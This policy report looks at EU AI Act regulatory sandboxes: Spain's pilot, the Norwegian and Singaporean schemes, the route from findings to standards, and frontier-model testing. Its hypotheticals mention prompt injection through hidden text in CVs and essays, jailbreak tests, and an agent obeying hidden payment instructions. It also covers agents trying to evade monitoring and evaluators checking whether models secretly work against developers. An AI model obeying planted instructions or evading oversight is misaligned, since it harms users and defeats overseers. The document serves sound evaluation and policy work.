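The same AESIA announcement describes the sandbox as a place to test systems "under real conditions", while the manual calls it a "theoretical" test environment focused on training and advice. The manual's description fits better, since the firms mostly worked with spreadsheets, advisers and a simulated assessment. The pilot therefore offers little experience of the supervised real-world tests that the AI Act allows.

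*El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) reports that 11 of the 12 systems completed the programme and that their providers received diplomas on 12 June 2026. The ministry did not explain what happened to the twelfth system or report how many systems passed the simulated assessment.

*Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, calls the last phase "verification of compliance". The Spanish version describes it as support for compliance, which is a weaker claim. A diploma shows that a firm finished the programme, but not that its system meets the AI Act's requirements.

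### What the Spanish guidelines owe to the projects

AESIA published 16 non-binding guides in December 2025. Two introduce the AI Act, 13 cover technical subjects such as data governance and incident reporting, and the last is the checklist manual. According to the manual, harmonised standards are expected to set out what a provider must do, while the guides suggest how to do it. A small firm may therefore find the guides more useful, although following them gives it no presumption of conformity.

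The Spanish government stated in *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) that the guides contained the conclusions of the sandbox. Marcelin similarly writes in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, that the Spanish experience enabled AESIA to publish them.

The guides themselves suggest a smaller role for the projects. AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025) explains that officials wrote earlier versions of the technical guides before the projects began, to help participants understand the law. It says the measures in them came from good practice in the software industry. AESIA's *Guía documentación técnica* (2025) refers readers to existing international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001.

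AESIA also bases the worked examples throughout the guides on five hypothetical systems rather than on the projects. The systems include an insulin pump and a program that estimates whether a police complaint is false. Readers learn how a requirement might apply to an insulin pump, but not what Tucuvi or Bit&Brain had to change.

Some features of the guides do have a visible link to the sandbox:

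- AESIA reports that participants tested the checklists successfully.
- The checklists let firms add their own measures because experience had shown that some already used other methods that were equally valid.
- The practical guide answers questions that participants often asked.
- Officials decided to publish the guides for all firms after seeing that they helped the participants.

The projects therefore tested the guidance and probably improved it, but the published documents do not attribute any technical measure to a particular project. Comparing the guides from before and after the sandbox would show how much the authorities learned. Participants' information is permanently confidential, but officials could publish the earlier versions with the changes marked, without revealing which firm prompted each change.

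Officials had also promised a public report on the sandbox's results. When the ministry closed the programme in June 2026, its announcement mentioned the guides and future publications on good practice, but not this report. AESIA dated the guides 10 December 2025, so this edition could not include anything the firms learned in the programme's last six months. It also predates the Digital Omnibus and the citation of EN 18286. AESIA has promised to update the guides regularly.

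### Norway and Singapore

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, started an AI sandbox before Spain did and has published much more about individual projects. The first participants, which it selected in 2021, included the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV). NAV wanted to predict how long people would be on sick leave so that its staff could decide who needed a follow-up meeting with their employer.

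Datatilsynet and NAV concluded that the law allowed NAV to use such a prediction to support a decision. It was less clear whether NAV could use people's past records to train the model. Datatilsynet published this distinction so other public bodies could check their own legal basis before they built a model. The project clarified the law and identified a question for legislators, but did not measure whether the predictions helped people on sick leave.

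In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot was not a regulatory sandbox in the AI Act's sense, because no authority supervised the participants' compliance with a particular law.

The testers found that general benchmarks often missed the risks of a specific application and that suitable test data rarely existed. They also had to examine the steps inside an application, since a correct final answer could hide an error in an earlier step. Models could help grade the results, but people had to check those grades. Singapore used these lessons in a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit covers false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts.

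The programmes in Spain, Norway and Singapore all produced results that other firms could use. Norway's are the easiest to trace because Datatilsynet published a report on each project. Singapore's are the most useful to evaluators because participants tested working applications. None of the three has shown that its participants later caused less harm than similar firms that did not take part.

### National sandboxes in late 2026

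Ahern collected information on all 27 Member States' preparations in June 2025. According to Marcelin's summary of the results, Spain had a sandbox in operation, five countries were setting one up, four had announced plans to do so, and 16 had not communicated any plans. These figures add up to 26, so one country is missing.

No later count on the same basis appears to exist, but the 2025 figures were out of date by December 2026 because the only sandbox in operation had closed. The decree behind it was due to expire after 36 months or when the AI Act became applicable, according to PwC Tax & Legal's *Creación del Sandbox regulatorio de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2023). Unless the government extended it, the decree expired by 10 November 2026.

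AESIA plans further sandboxes under a new AI bill that the Spanish government approved in May 2026. Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Responsible Use and Governance of AI* describes the bill as still before parliament after the 30 June deadline for amendments. Spain, the country with the most sandbox experience, therefore had no firm date for its next sandbox call.

Other governments had good reasons to wait. The Digital Omnibus had given them an extra year, and a country that opened a sandbox before the Commission adopted the common procedures risked having to redesign it.

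Countries that had announced no plans in 2025 may still have had experience with sandboxes. By Ahern's count, 19 Member States had financial technology sandboxes in 2024. Data protection authorities in France and Denmark have also run sandboxes for AI under data protection law. But the authority that will run a country's AI Act sandbox may not be the one with this experience.

### Too few specialists

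Spain's pilot had 40 expert advisers for 12 systems, as well as officials and contractors. At the same ratio, it would have needed about 147 advisers to admit all 44 applicants. Smaller countries would struggle to find that many, especially because their authorities compete with technology firms for staff.

*Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) recommends that countries run joint sandboxes. The authorities could share specialists and use existing European facilities for testing AI in areas such as healthcare and manufacturing. They would have to agree on which languages to use and how to divide places between countries. The paper suggests fixing each country's share in advance or making it proportional to the number of applications.

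A joint sandbox uses specialists more efficiently, but it cannot make up for a shortage of experts that all the participating countries share, such as in medical AI. Ahern cites a World Bank finding that innovation hubs, which answer firms' questions without supervising a full test, can help far more small firms than sandboxes can. Authorities could keep sandboxes for questions that need a test and answer simpler ones through hubs and published guidance.

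### Different levels of strictness

Ahern warns that authorities may interpret the AI Act differently and firms may then choose the most convenient country, which she calls "sandbox arbitrage". For instance, one authority might accept a bias test with 100 job applicants while another asks for 1,000. A recruitment firm could choose the easier test and present the exit report throughout the EU.

The prediction that firms will choose the sandboxes of lenient authorities is untested, because firms have not yet had several AI Act sandboxes to choose from. The benefit of choosing a lenient authority is also limited, since other authorities can still ask for more evidence.

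Ahern called on the Commission and the AI Board to coordinate national sandboxes closely. The common procedures provide some of this coordination, but two authorities can fill in the same template and still disagree about an acceptable error rate. Joint sandboxes would do more to prevent such disagreements, because the participating authorities would have to agree on each test. Harmonised standards with specific test methods would also help, but they are not ready.

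### Volunteers and close contact with regulators

Firms decide whether to apply for a sandbox, and authorities then choose among the applicants. Firms that expect to fail badly, or that pay little attention to the law, will probably not apply. The Spanish participants had also scored well on innovation and public benefit. Their experience may show which requirements cause confusion, but it cannot show how well most firms comply or what compliance costs them.

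One remedy is to admit a wider range of projects. Marcelin cites a proposal by Novelli and colleagues for flexible entry criteria and separate support for early and late projects. Spain gave priority to variety across sectors. These measures make the sample more diverse, but it still consists of volunteers. To learn about firms that don't volunteer, authorities would need ordinary inspections or a comparison group like the one in the UK funding study.

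Ponce Solé (2026) also warns in *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España* that participants may gain an unfair advantage over competitors, and that officials who depend on them for technical knowledge may start to defend their interests, a problem known as regulatory capture. He adds that sandboxes have become fashionable because they make an administration look modern. An authority that wants a success story has a reason to choose easy projects and publish little about failures.

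Ponce Solé recommends better coordination, clearer governance and stronger safeguards. Spain's AI bill would partly meet these recommendations by requiring the authorities responsible for sector policy and fundamental rights to take part in every AI sandbox. It is harder for one firm to influence officials from several bodies. Publishing results would reduce participants' advantage over competitors, who could learn from the same tests.

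### Weak reasons to apply

Ahern gives three reasons why AI firms may avoid sandboxes: they may have to reveal confidential information, the authority cannot relax the AI Act's requirements for them, and they leave without the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would give them.

Spain nevertheless received nearly four applications for each place. This suggests that free expert advice can attract firms even without legal privileges, at least when no harmonised standard is available. As the Commission cites more standards after EN 18286, sandboxes will have to attract firms mainly by helping with questions that a general standard cannot answer, such as how accurate an unusual product needs to be.

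Novelli and colleagues propose a simpler conformity assessment for firms that complete a sandbox. This would mainly attract firms that need an outside assessor. Longo and colleagues suggest combining tests under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, so that a firm covered by both laws could address them in one project.

Sandboxes may also attract firms because investors value participation. Ponce Solé notes that a certificate of successful testing can help a firm find finance, which is consistent with the UK results. But investors may treat the certificate as proof of quality even where it only records that the firm completed the programme, as in Spain. Authorities could reduce this risk by stating on every certificate what they tested, what they found and what they did not examine.

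## How can sandbox findings feed into standards?

A sandbox finding can become part of a standard if someone turns it into a repeatable test, compares it with results from other projects and proposes it to a standards committee. The AI Act requires authorities to record and report what happens in their sandboxes, but it leaves proposals to committees voluntary. The pilots that researchers had described by late 2026 were still far from making such a proposal.

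### From one project to a general rule

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to have an "appropriate" level of robustness. This means roughly that they keep working properly when their inputs contain errors or someone tries to manipulate them. The article gives no figure or test for robustness. One firm's attempt to supply them for its sorting software could lead to a general rule in six steps.

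| Step | Who acts | What EU law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find an unclear requirement | The firm raises it and the authority selects the project | Common selection criteria; no firm has to apply |
| Make it measurable | The firm and the authority, sometimes with outside testers | A sandbox plan, but no particular test |
| Record the result | The authority | An exit report; publication needs both sides' consent |
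| Compare projects | National authorities, the AI Office and the AI Board | Annual reports, but no set method of comparison |
| Write guidance | National authorities, the Board or the Commission | National guidance is optional |
| Propose a text to a standards committee | Anyone with access through a national standards body | Nothing |

Comparing tests across sandboxes is the least developed step. Besides their annual reports, authorities must send the AI Office and the Board a final report, according to the text of the Act on Prighter's website. The Commission and the Board must take any exit report they are allowed to read into account "as appropriate", as ai-act-law.eu shows. Neither duty includes a method for comparing a test in Portugal with a different one in Austria. Under the recitals of the implementing regulation, which Europalov reproduces, the Board and the Commission should evaluate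 the sandboxes together. That evaluation covers the sandboxes' impact and management, so it may not compare test methods.

The annual reports will also come late. The first is due a year after an authority sets up its sandbox, so a country that opens one on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, will not have to report until August 2028. By then, makers of recruitment software will have had to comply with the high-risk rules for eight months.

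Under recital 18, authorities should facilitate the involvement of national or European standardisation organisations "where appropriate". An authority can therefore decide not to involve them, and the recital places no duty on the standards bodies. An official or tester from the sandbox could also join the national standards body's AI committee and propose a text there, or comment on a draft during the enquiry. The AI Office is well placed to help because it receives the annual reports and has observers in the standards committee JTC 21.

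### The map of a regulatory learning space

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) sets out who could learn from applying the Act and which rules they could improve as a result. Its map has three axes: the type of AI system, what the law protects (such as health or fundamental rights), and the kind of learning. Individuals and firms learn, and firms and authorities also learn from dealing with each other. Rule-makers can then study all these experiences and revise the rules. The paper's term for this is "meta-learning", and writing a harmonised standard is one example.

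A table in the paper by Lewis and colleagues connects 23 kinds of meta-learning with 14 kinds of activity in firms and enforcement. Its arrows show information passing from sandboxes to harmonised standards, common specifications and guidelines, and new requirements passing back to sandboxes. The researchers drew arrows where they thought a useful exchange was likely, but they did not trace an actual finding along any of them.

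The map is useful mainly because it shows sandboxes as one of several sources of evidence. Inspections, certification and real-world trials can reveal the same problems. If recruitment software fails in a sandbox and inspectors find the same fault in products already on sale, a committee has a better reason to act than it would from the sandbox result alone.

Lewis and colleagues also describe two problems that arise once a finding reaches a standards body. First, the bodies' own guidelines exclude legal compliance from the main text of a standard, so a harmonised standard links its clauses to the law in a separate annex. A committee therefore can't simply adopt an authority's conclusion that a product satisfies Article 15, and someone has to rewrite it as a technical requirement, such as "test the software with these inputs and report the share of changed decisions". Second, the Commission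 had asked JTC 21 only for standards that apply across sectors. A finding about medical devices might belong with a different committee, and joint work between committees tends to be slow.

### Bathtubs and boundary negotiation

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) examines how one firm's experience becomes useful to the people who write rules. It starts from "Coleman's bathtub", a sociological model named after James Coleman. In this model, rules at the top put pressure on individuals at the bottom, who adapt and influence one another until their combined behaviour affects the top again. For the AI Act, the paper places the Commission at the top and firms at the bottom.

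One firm's experience is usually not enough evidence to change a rule, so the paper adds a middle level of organisations that explain rules to firms and combine what firms report. This level includes standards bodies, which the paper calls "Standardisers", and the AI Office when it develops codes of practice. If no organisation at this level collects firms' results, even extensive testing may not improve a standard.

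The paper also examines how people in a sandbox agree on what a requirement means. The same requirement may be a design specification to an engineer and an obligation to a lawyer. To work together, they need documents in which they can propose and adjust a shared meaning. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues call these documents "boundary negotiating artifacts", and an exit report can be one. A standards committee may find the report's explanation of why the participants chose a test more useful than the score, because the reasoning may apply to other products.

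The paper's most contentious claim is that some legal uncertainty is necessary. If a committee fixes every metric and threshold early, firms and authorities have nothing left to work out, and the standard may not suit the next generation of systems. The paper favours a common core with room for different uses. It also warns that organisations with more money and expertise can steer the process.

This may not reassure a small firm that must comply in December 2027. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues accept that legal certainty is the long-term aim, and they reject deliberate vagueness. But they give no criterion for deciding when a requirement is ready for a standard. They didn't test their account in a sandbox, and they discuss two software frameworks only as illustrations.

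### MARLA

*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) presents the process as a cycle of five steps (Map, Assess, Report, Learn and Adapt) and illustrates it with real projects. Mapping turns a legal requirement into a test, assessment runs the test, and reporting puts the result in a form that others can compare. Learning combines the results, and adaptation changes a product, a guideline, a standard or the law itself. The cycle runs at local, national and European levels.

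The model draws attention to lessons that a firm could easily lose if it kept only the final score. In the first pilot, for example, researchers and bank staff tested a chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg for bias. They began with seven groups of customer characteristics, such as country of origin, and expanded the list to eleven after talking to the customer service team. They then wrote more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German, which led to thousands of test runs.

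The tests found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filters refused some requests that mentioned certain communities and accepted similar requests that mentioned others. A test for offensive answers alone would have missed this. The bank decided to reduce the false refusals. It had no duty to report them, because the Act requires formal reports only for matters such as serious incidents. A standards committee could use this finding, for example by requiring bias tests to count refusals, but only if someone outside the bank told the committee about it.

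The second pilot came closer to a regulatory sandbox. Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps organisations assess data protection risks, took part in EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that supports the development of sandboxes. EUSAiR's legal experts played the role of the authority. The agent was not high-risk, but Covenance still asked for robustness and accuracy tests. The agent's performance differed enough between English, French and Italian that a test in one language would have been misleading.

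The pilot's testing also had weaknesses. No data protection specialist was available to establish the correct answers, so the testers had to assume them. Covenance paid the full cost of running the models, which limited the number of tests. Buscemi and colleagues write that EUSAiR "would" refer the cost problem to the AI Office, so even this finding had not gone through the full process they describe.

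A third case, on the step from national to European level, is only a prospective illustration. The paper does not claim that the cases validate MARLA, and it notes the lack of a comparison group. The pilots show that people can use the model to describe a project and notice its lessons. They do not show that using MARLA improves a project's evidence, or that a standards committee would accept that evidence.

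### How the Sandbox Configurator works

The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator is open-source software that helps users get from a legal requirement to a comparable report. In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) derived 11 requirements for the software from the Act's sandbox rules, consultations with authorities and their own testing experience. For example, it must accept tests from many sources and be able to run on the provider's own computers.

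The maker of the recruitment software would use it in four stages:

1. The firm fills in a questionnaire about the software's sector, users, risk category and the qualities to assess. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile, which the firm can correct.
2. A technical tester consults the firm and selects tests from a catalogue. The authority can insist on a minimum set.
3. The Configurator runs the tests and stores the results in a shared data format, together with the settings, datasets and legal requirements.
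4. Engineers, lawyers and officials see the results on separate dashboards. The Configurator then produces reports for different readers, such as a public summary and a file for the authority.

People still have to link tests to legal requirements. Whoever contributes a test can declare which requirements it addresses, but no authority endorses these declarations. The catalogue contained ten tools for testing the safety and robustness of language models and the performance of conventional machine learning. A firm that influences which tests are selected could avoid one it expects to fail. The final report lists the selected tests, so an authority can at least see which tests were left out.

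Buscemi and colleagues tried part of the Configurator in a EUSAiR pilot, apparently the one with Covenance. They showed that results from two different tests could be put into the shared format and combined in one report, which EUSAiR attached to its exit report. One test found the assistant vulnerable to jailbreaks. The firm added safeguards and the assistant did better in a later run, but the paper gives no success rates for either run. They did not try the component that runs tests, the questionnaire, or the log meant to reveal tampering.

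The pilot had only one project, so it could not show that the Configurator makes results comparable between sandboxes. The two published accounts also differ on the jailbreak test. *MARLA* says the testers used an extended version, while *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* says they used it as released. If both describe the same tests, testers at another sandbox would not know which version to repeat. Testers need to record such choices accurately for a shared format to help.

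### A hypothetical comparison of three sandboxes

Suppose sandboxes in three countries each examine a different firm's recruitment software, which sorts CVs into "interview" and "reject". To assess robustness, each authority changes the CVs in ways that should not affect the decision, then counts how often the decision stays the same.

| Sandbox | Change to each CV | CVs tested | Decisions unchanged |
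|---|---|---|---|
| A | Typing errors | 400 | 384 (96%) |
| B | Different wording | 200 | 172 (86%) |
| C | Hidden text telling the software to choose the applicant, in five versions | 100 | 59 (59%) |

A standards committee could not conclude that product A is the most robust, because it was tested only against typing errors, while product C was tested against deliberate manipulation. Sandbox C also counted a CV as a success only if the software resisted all five versions of it. If the software resists each version 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, its chance of resisting all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. With one version per CV, product C would then have scored about 90 per cent, ahead of product B.

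An average would be no better, because it depends on how many CVs each sandbox tested. Across all 700 CVs, the decision stayed the same in 615 cases, or about 88 per cent. If sandbox A had tested 100 CVs and sandbox C 400, with the same success rates, the average would have been 72 per cent for the same products.

The committee could still learn that all three tests are feasible and that a robustness standard for this kind of software should cover manipulation, since the hidden text changed at least one decision for 41 of the 100 CVs in sandbox C. The standard should also specify the type of change, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It would need a separate accuracy test, because software that rejected every applicant would score 100 per cent on all three robustness tests.

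To compare the products, the sandboxes could each run all three tests, using 400 CVs and one attempt per CV. Suppose they get these results:

| Product | Typing errors | Different wording | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 84% | 70% |
| B | 97% | 86% | 88% |
| C | 95% | 85% | 90% |

Product A seemed the best, but it is now clearly the weakest against manipulation. The products score almost the same on the typing-error test, so a good score on it is weak evidence of other kinds of robustness. The committee would have good reason to require separate results for each test.

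The figures would still provide no basis for a pass mark. A threshold of 85 per cent for hidden text would exclude product A and admit the other two, but the figures do not show whether it is acceptable for manipulation to succeed in 15 cases out of 100. That depends on the harm to honest applicants and on whether a recruiter would notice. Results from three volunteered products also can't show how common the weakness is among all recruitment products.

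### Obstacles and remedies

Confidentiality can distort the evidence as well as reduce it. If six of ten products pass a test and only their makers agree to publish, a standards committee will see six successes and no failures. Before anyone knows the results, an authority could ask firms to agree in the sandbox plan to let it publish the test method and include their scores in anonymous totals. Committees often need the method most, and it may reveal little about the product. Anonymous totals protect firms less well in small groups, because competitors may guess which score belongs to whom.

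Sandboxes will also produce few results at first, and those results will depend partly on what firms can afford to test. Covenance could pay for only a limited number of tests, whereas a richer firm could have run more and had more influence on the evidence. Buscemi and colleagues suggest sharing infrastructure or costs. They also propose that firms outside sandboxes describe unclear requirements and inadequate tests in their conformity assessment documents, which would give authorities evidence from firms that didn't volunteer. National priorities can leave further gaps, for instance if ten countries study recruitment and none studies education. The AI Office must publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes, which could help authorities notice such gaps early.

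Common templates cannot solve the problem in the recruitment example, because the tests themselves differed. Authorities could agree on one small test for all similar products and let each sandbox add its own tests. The shared test would make the products comparable, and the others could reveal weaknesses it misses. The Council recommendation of December 2026 encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. Such guidance could include a method for comparing tests.

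The hardest obstacle is that standards bodies have no duty to use the findings. *MARLA* cites Allen's review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating firms improved the wider regulatory system. In its next standardisation request, the Commission could require committees to consider published sandbox results and explain why they reject any. Requiring committees to adopt the results would go too far, since a firm might promote a test that its own product passes easily. Before a committee adopts a test, a second sandbox should repeat it on another firm's product.

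Findings from the new sandboxes will probably arrive too late for the first editions of the AI standards. Under the accelerated procedure, however, JTC 21 is supposed to start preparing the second edition of a standard as soon as it publishes the first. Authorities that agree on a shared test before their sandboxes open could have comparable results ready for the second editions.

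## Can sandboxes be used for frontier models?

A frontier developer can bring a product built on its model into an AI Act sandbox, but not the model alone. Article 57 provides sandboxes for "innovative AI systems", whereas the main frontier duties concern models. The omission of models is probably deliberate, because the Act names both systems and models where a provision covers both. Article 2(1)(a), in Osborne Clarke's redline, lists providers of AI systems and providers of general-purpose models separately.

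The July 2026 amendments partly close this gap. The AI Office, which supervises the models, may now open its own sandbox for some of the systems that run on them.

### The AI Office's sandbox

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus, added Article 57(3a) to the AI Act. The new provision limits the sandbox to systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1), chiefly those built by the developer of the underlying model. Google's Gemini assistant would qualify even if one Google company trained the model and another sold the assistant. A system within a very large online platform or search engine would also qualify, whoever developed the model.

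National authorities still supervise some products of frontier developers. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), these include regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems for law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the administration of justice. If Anthropic sold a tool to help judges research the law, for example, the tool would belong in a national sandbox.

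Smaller firms get priority, but probably few of them develop both a general-purpose model and the product that runs on it, as this scope requires. The most obvious applicants, such as OpenAI and Google, would have to wait behind any small firm that met the criteria, but they would not be excluded. If the Office had five places and three suitable small firms applied, two places would be left.

In December 2026, the EU-level sandbox was still only a legal possibility. Article 57(3a) permits one but does not require it, although The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society organisation, writes that the reform "creates" one. The implementing regulation of November 2026, which Europalov reproduces, would apply to such a sandbox, but it too says only that the AI Office "may" establish it. In January 2026, the law firm CMS expected the Office to run the sandbox from 2028, based on the Commission's proposal,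 but Article 57(3a) as adopted gives no date.

### Three hypothetical applicants

Suppose a start-up builds software that uses Anthropic's Claude to mark school essays. Exam scoring is a high-risk use, and the start-up did not develop the model, so it would apply to a national sandbox, where it would have priority. The start-up tests the software on 200 essays, each with a hidden sentence asking for the top mark, and the software raises the mark in 30 cases. The start-up then removes hidden text before the essays reach the model, and the number falls to two.

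The authority has now learned something about a frontier model but can do little about the model itself. The start-up cannot retrain Claude, and other products that use Claude may have the same weakness. Anthropic has no part in the sandbox plan unless it joins as a partner. Article 25(4) of the Act helps somewhat by requiring the start-up and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the start-up needs to comply.

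Suppose OpenAI wants to test a new agent that books travel and pays bills. OpenAI developed both the agent and the model, so the agent falls under the AI Office's supervision. Until the Office opens its sandbox, OpenAI probably has nowhere to apply, because Article 57(3a) preserves national sandboxes for systems under national supervision and the recitals say that the two levels should not overlap. If the Office admitted the agent, the project would come close to a sandbox for a frontier model. For example, if a test showed that the agent obeys hidden instructions to send money to a stranger, OpenAI could retrain the model as well as add a filter.

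A developer that has trained a model but built no product around it cannot apply to any AI Act sandbox. It might add a simple chat window and call the result an AI system. The authority would then have to decide whether this was a real product in development. Even if the authority accepted the application, the sandbox plan would cover only the chat system. It would not cover training, the protection of the model's files or the model's other uses inside the company, although many frontier risks arise in these areas.

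Releasing the model for free as a "beta" would not help the developer either. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains that the Act's definitions of market release can include free supply, whatever the developer calls the product. The developer would then have a provider's duties and would have missed the chance to test before release.

### What a large developer would gain

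A large developer would gain less from a sandbox than a small firm would. It has its own lawyers and already talks to the AI Office about its models. It may have to pay the actual cost of the authority's services. A general assistant is usually not a high-risk system, so an exit report that speeds up conformity assessment would be of little use.

The developer might still value an official's view on an unclear question before release. For example, it could ask how an AI agent that books travel should obtain the user's consent before making a payment, or how closely a person has to supervise it. The answer would be more useful if officials had seen the agent fail than if they had only read about it.

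Protection from fines could be worth more, but its extent is uncertain. OpenAI could argue that following the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance protects it from fines over its duty to evaluate the underlying model. The Commission could reply that these covered only the agent. The Commission's reading makes more sense, since otherwise a project about travel bookings would protect OpenAI from fines for poorly testing the model for biological-weapons risks, even though nobody in the sandbox had examined that test. A sandbox plan could avoid the dispute by listing the duties it covers.

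### What the authority would need

An investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion gives an idea of the work involved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

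A sandbox authority would therefore need specialists who could tell when data were missing. The July amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so they do not guarantee a particular sum. They also allow the Office to appoint independent experts and auditors to help it supervise the systems covered by Article 75(1).

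Officials would need secure access too. If they worked on the developer's premises, the model's files would stay in one place, but the developer would control the computers and the logs. If the Commission ran the model in its own environment, it could check the results independently, but the model could then be stolen from either place. As a compromise, the model could stay on the developer's servers while officials sent it their own tests and kept their own copy of the logs.

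Testing also takes a lot of computing power. Suppose the Office ran 100 hacking tasks with the settings from the public institutes' joint exercise, which were ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. One complete run could use 2.5 billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Testing five versions of a model with four sets of safeguards would take 20 runs and could cost $500,000. The Office could charge a large developer for this, but would normally have to pay for a small firm's tests itself.

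An AI agent could reach an outside computer within minutes, long before officials had met to suspend the test. The sandbox plan would therefore need automatic stops, for instance when an agent first tries to switch off monitoring. It should also name the person who may restart the test. Suspension would end only the sandbox test, so the Commission would have to use its separate enforcement powers to restrict the model elsewhere.

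### Sandboxes that waive rules

AI Act sandboxes leave the Act's requirements in place, but some governments have considered sandboxes that suspend rules. US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would let AI companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that hinder a product. A waiver would last two years, and the office could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. Applicants would have to describe their product's risks and how they planned to limit them.

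In October 2025, the British government asked for views on a similar proposal, the AI Growth Lab. Officials would relax specific rules for a limited time while firms tested products under supervision, and the government could make successful changes permanent. The government suggested healthcare, professional services, transport and advanced manufacturing as possible fields. Neither proposal had legal force yet.

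Such waivers help when an old rule, such as one requiring a human signature on a certain document, blocks a useful product. They are less useful for frontier testing. The United States has few federal rules on frontier models to waive, and the bill as introduced would not suspend state laws such as California's SB 53. In the EU, waiving Article 55 would release a developer from the evaluations that the authority wanted to learn about. A narrower exemption might be useful, for example to let evaluators handle material they could not otherwise legally possess, but it would need strict limits.

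### The case for a frontier sandbox

The argument for admitting models to sandboxes begins with the vagueness of their providers' duties. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, but developers and officials may not discover that they disagree about what this means until after an incident. In a sandbox, they could examine the question earlier. For instance, if a developer claimed that its monitoring software detects 95 per cent of an agent's attempts to evade control, officials could test that figure by designing attempts the developer had not seen.

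Other developers could benefit if the authority published the method. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that sandbox reports can also recommend changes to the Act. For example, a project with a large developer's own agent might show that officials could not judge the agent without examining how the developer trained the model. The AI Office could then recommend extending Article 57 to models.

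The Commission can already demand documents and evaluate models, so a sandbox would give it little new power. The sandbox's advantage would be earlier and more open cooperation. This depends on developers showing officials problems they would otherwise keep to themselves, which a developer under investigation may be reluctant to do.

### The case against

Regulatory capture would be a greater danger here than in an ordinary sandbox because so few companies develop frontier models. A national authority might work with a different start-up every few months, while the AI Office would deal with the same companies for years and depend on them for technical knowledge. The Office could assign the sandbox and enforcement to separate teams. But developers would be more guarded if the teams shared information, and investigators would lose much of the sandbox's benefit if the teams did not. Outside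 experts and published test methods would reduce the risk of capture without requiring complete separation.

Customers might also mistake participation for approval, since companies could advertise a model as "tested with the EU AI Office". The Good Lobby warns that a sandbox should not become a "regulatory shortcut". It adds that EU data protection bodies have raised concerns about the role of data protection authorities when an EU-level project uses personal data. The AI Office could require participants that mention the sandbox to publish what the Office had not tested. This would prevent the most misleading claims, although few customers would read the details.

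The most practical objection is that a sandbox would take up specialists' time. A project that occupied four specialists for eight months would use 32 months of work that they could have spent investigating incidents. Fees could pay for the computers but would not quickly produce more people who understand frontier models. Supporters can reply that the specialists would learn things useful for enforcement. That is more convincing when a project studies a question that affects several developers, such as how to isolate a test environment, than when it studies one company's product. While the AI Office is short of specialists, a few narrow projects on shared questions are easier to justify than a general sandbox for frontier models.

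### Embedded evaluators

The arrangement most like a frontier sandbox is private. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" can examine models during training and internal use, which AI Act sandboxes do not cover.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from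 METR had begun receiving employee-like access.

OpenAI moved more slowly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published principles for assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour, while Goodfire studies their internal workings.

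#### What evaluators may see

| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Levels of risk, incidents and safety practices | No user data, legal information or details of model architecture |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
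| OpenAI: METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
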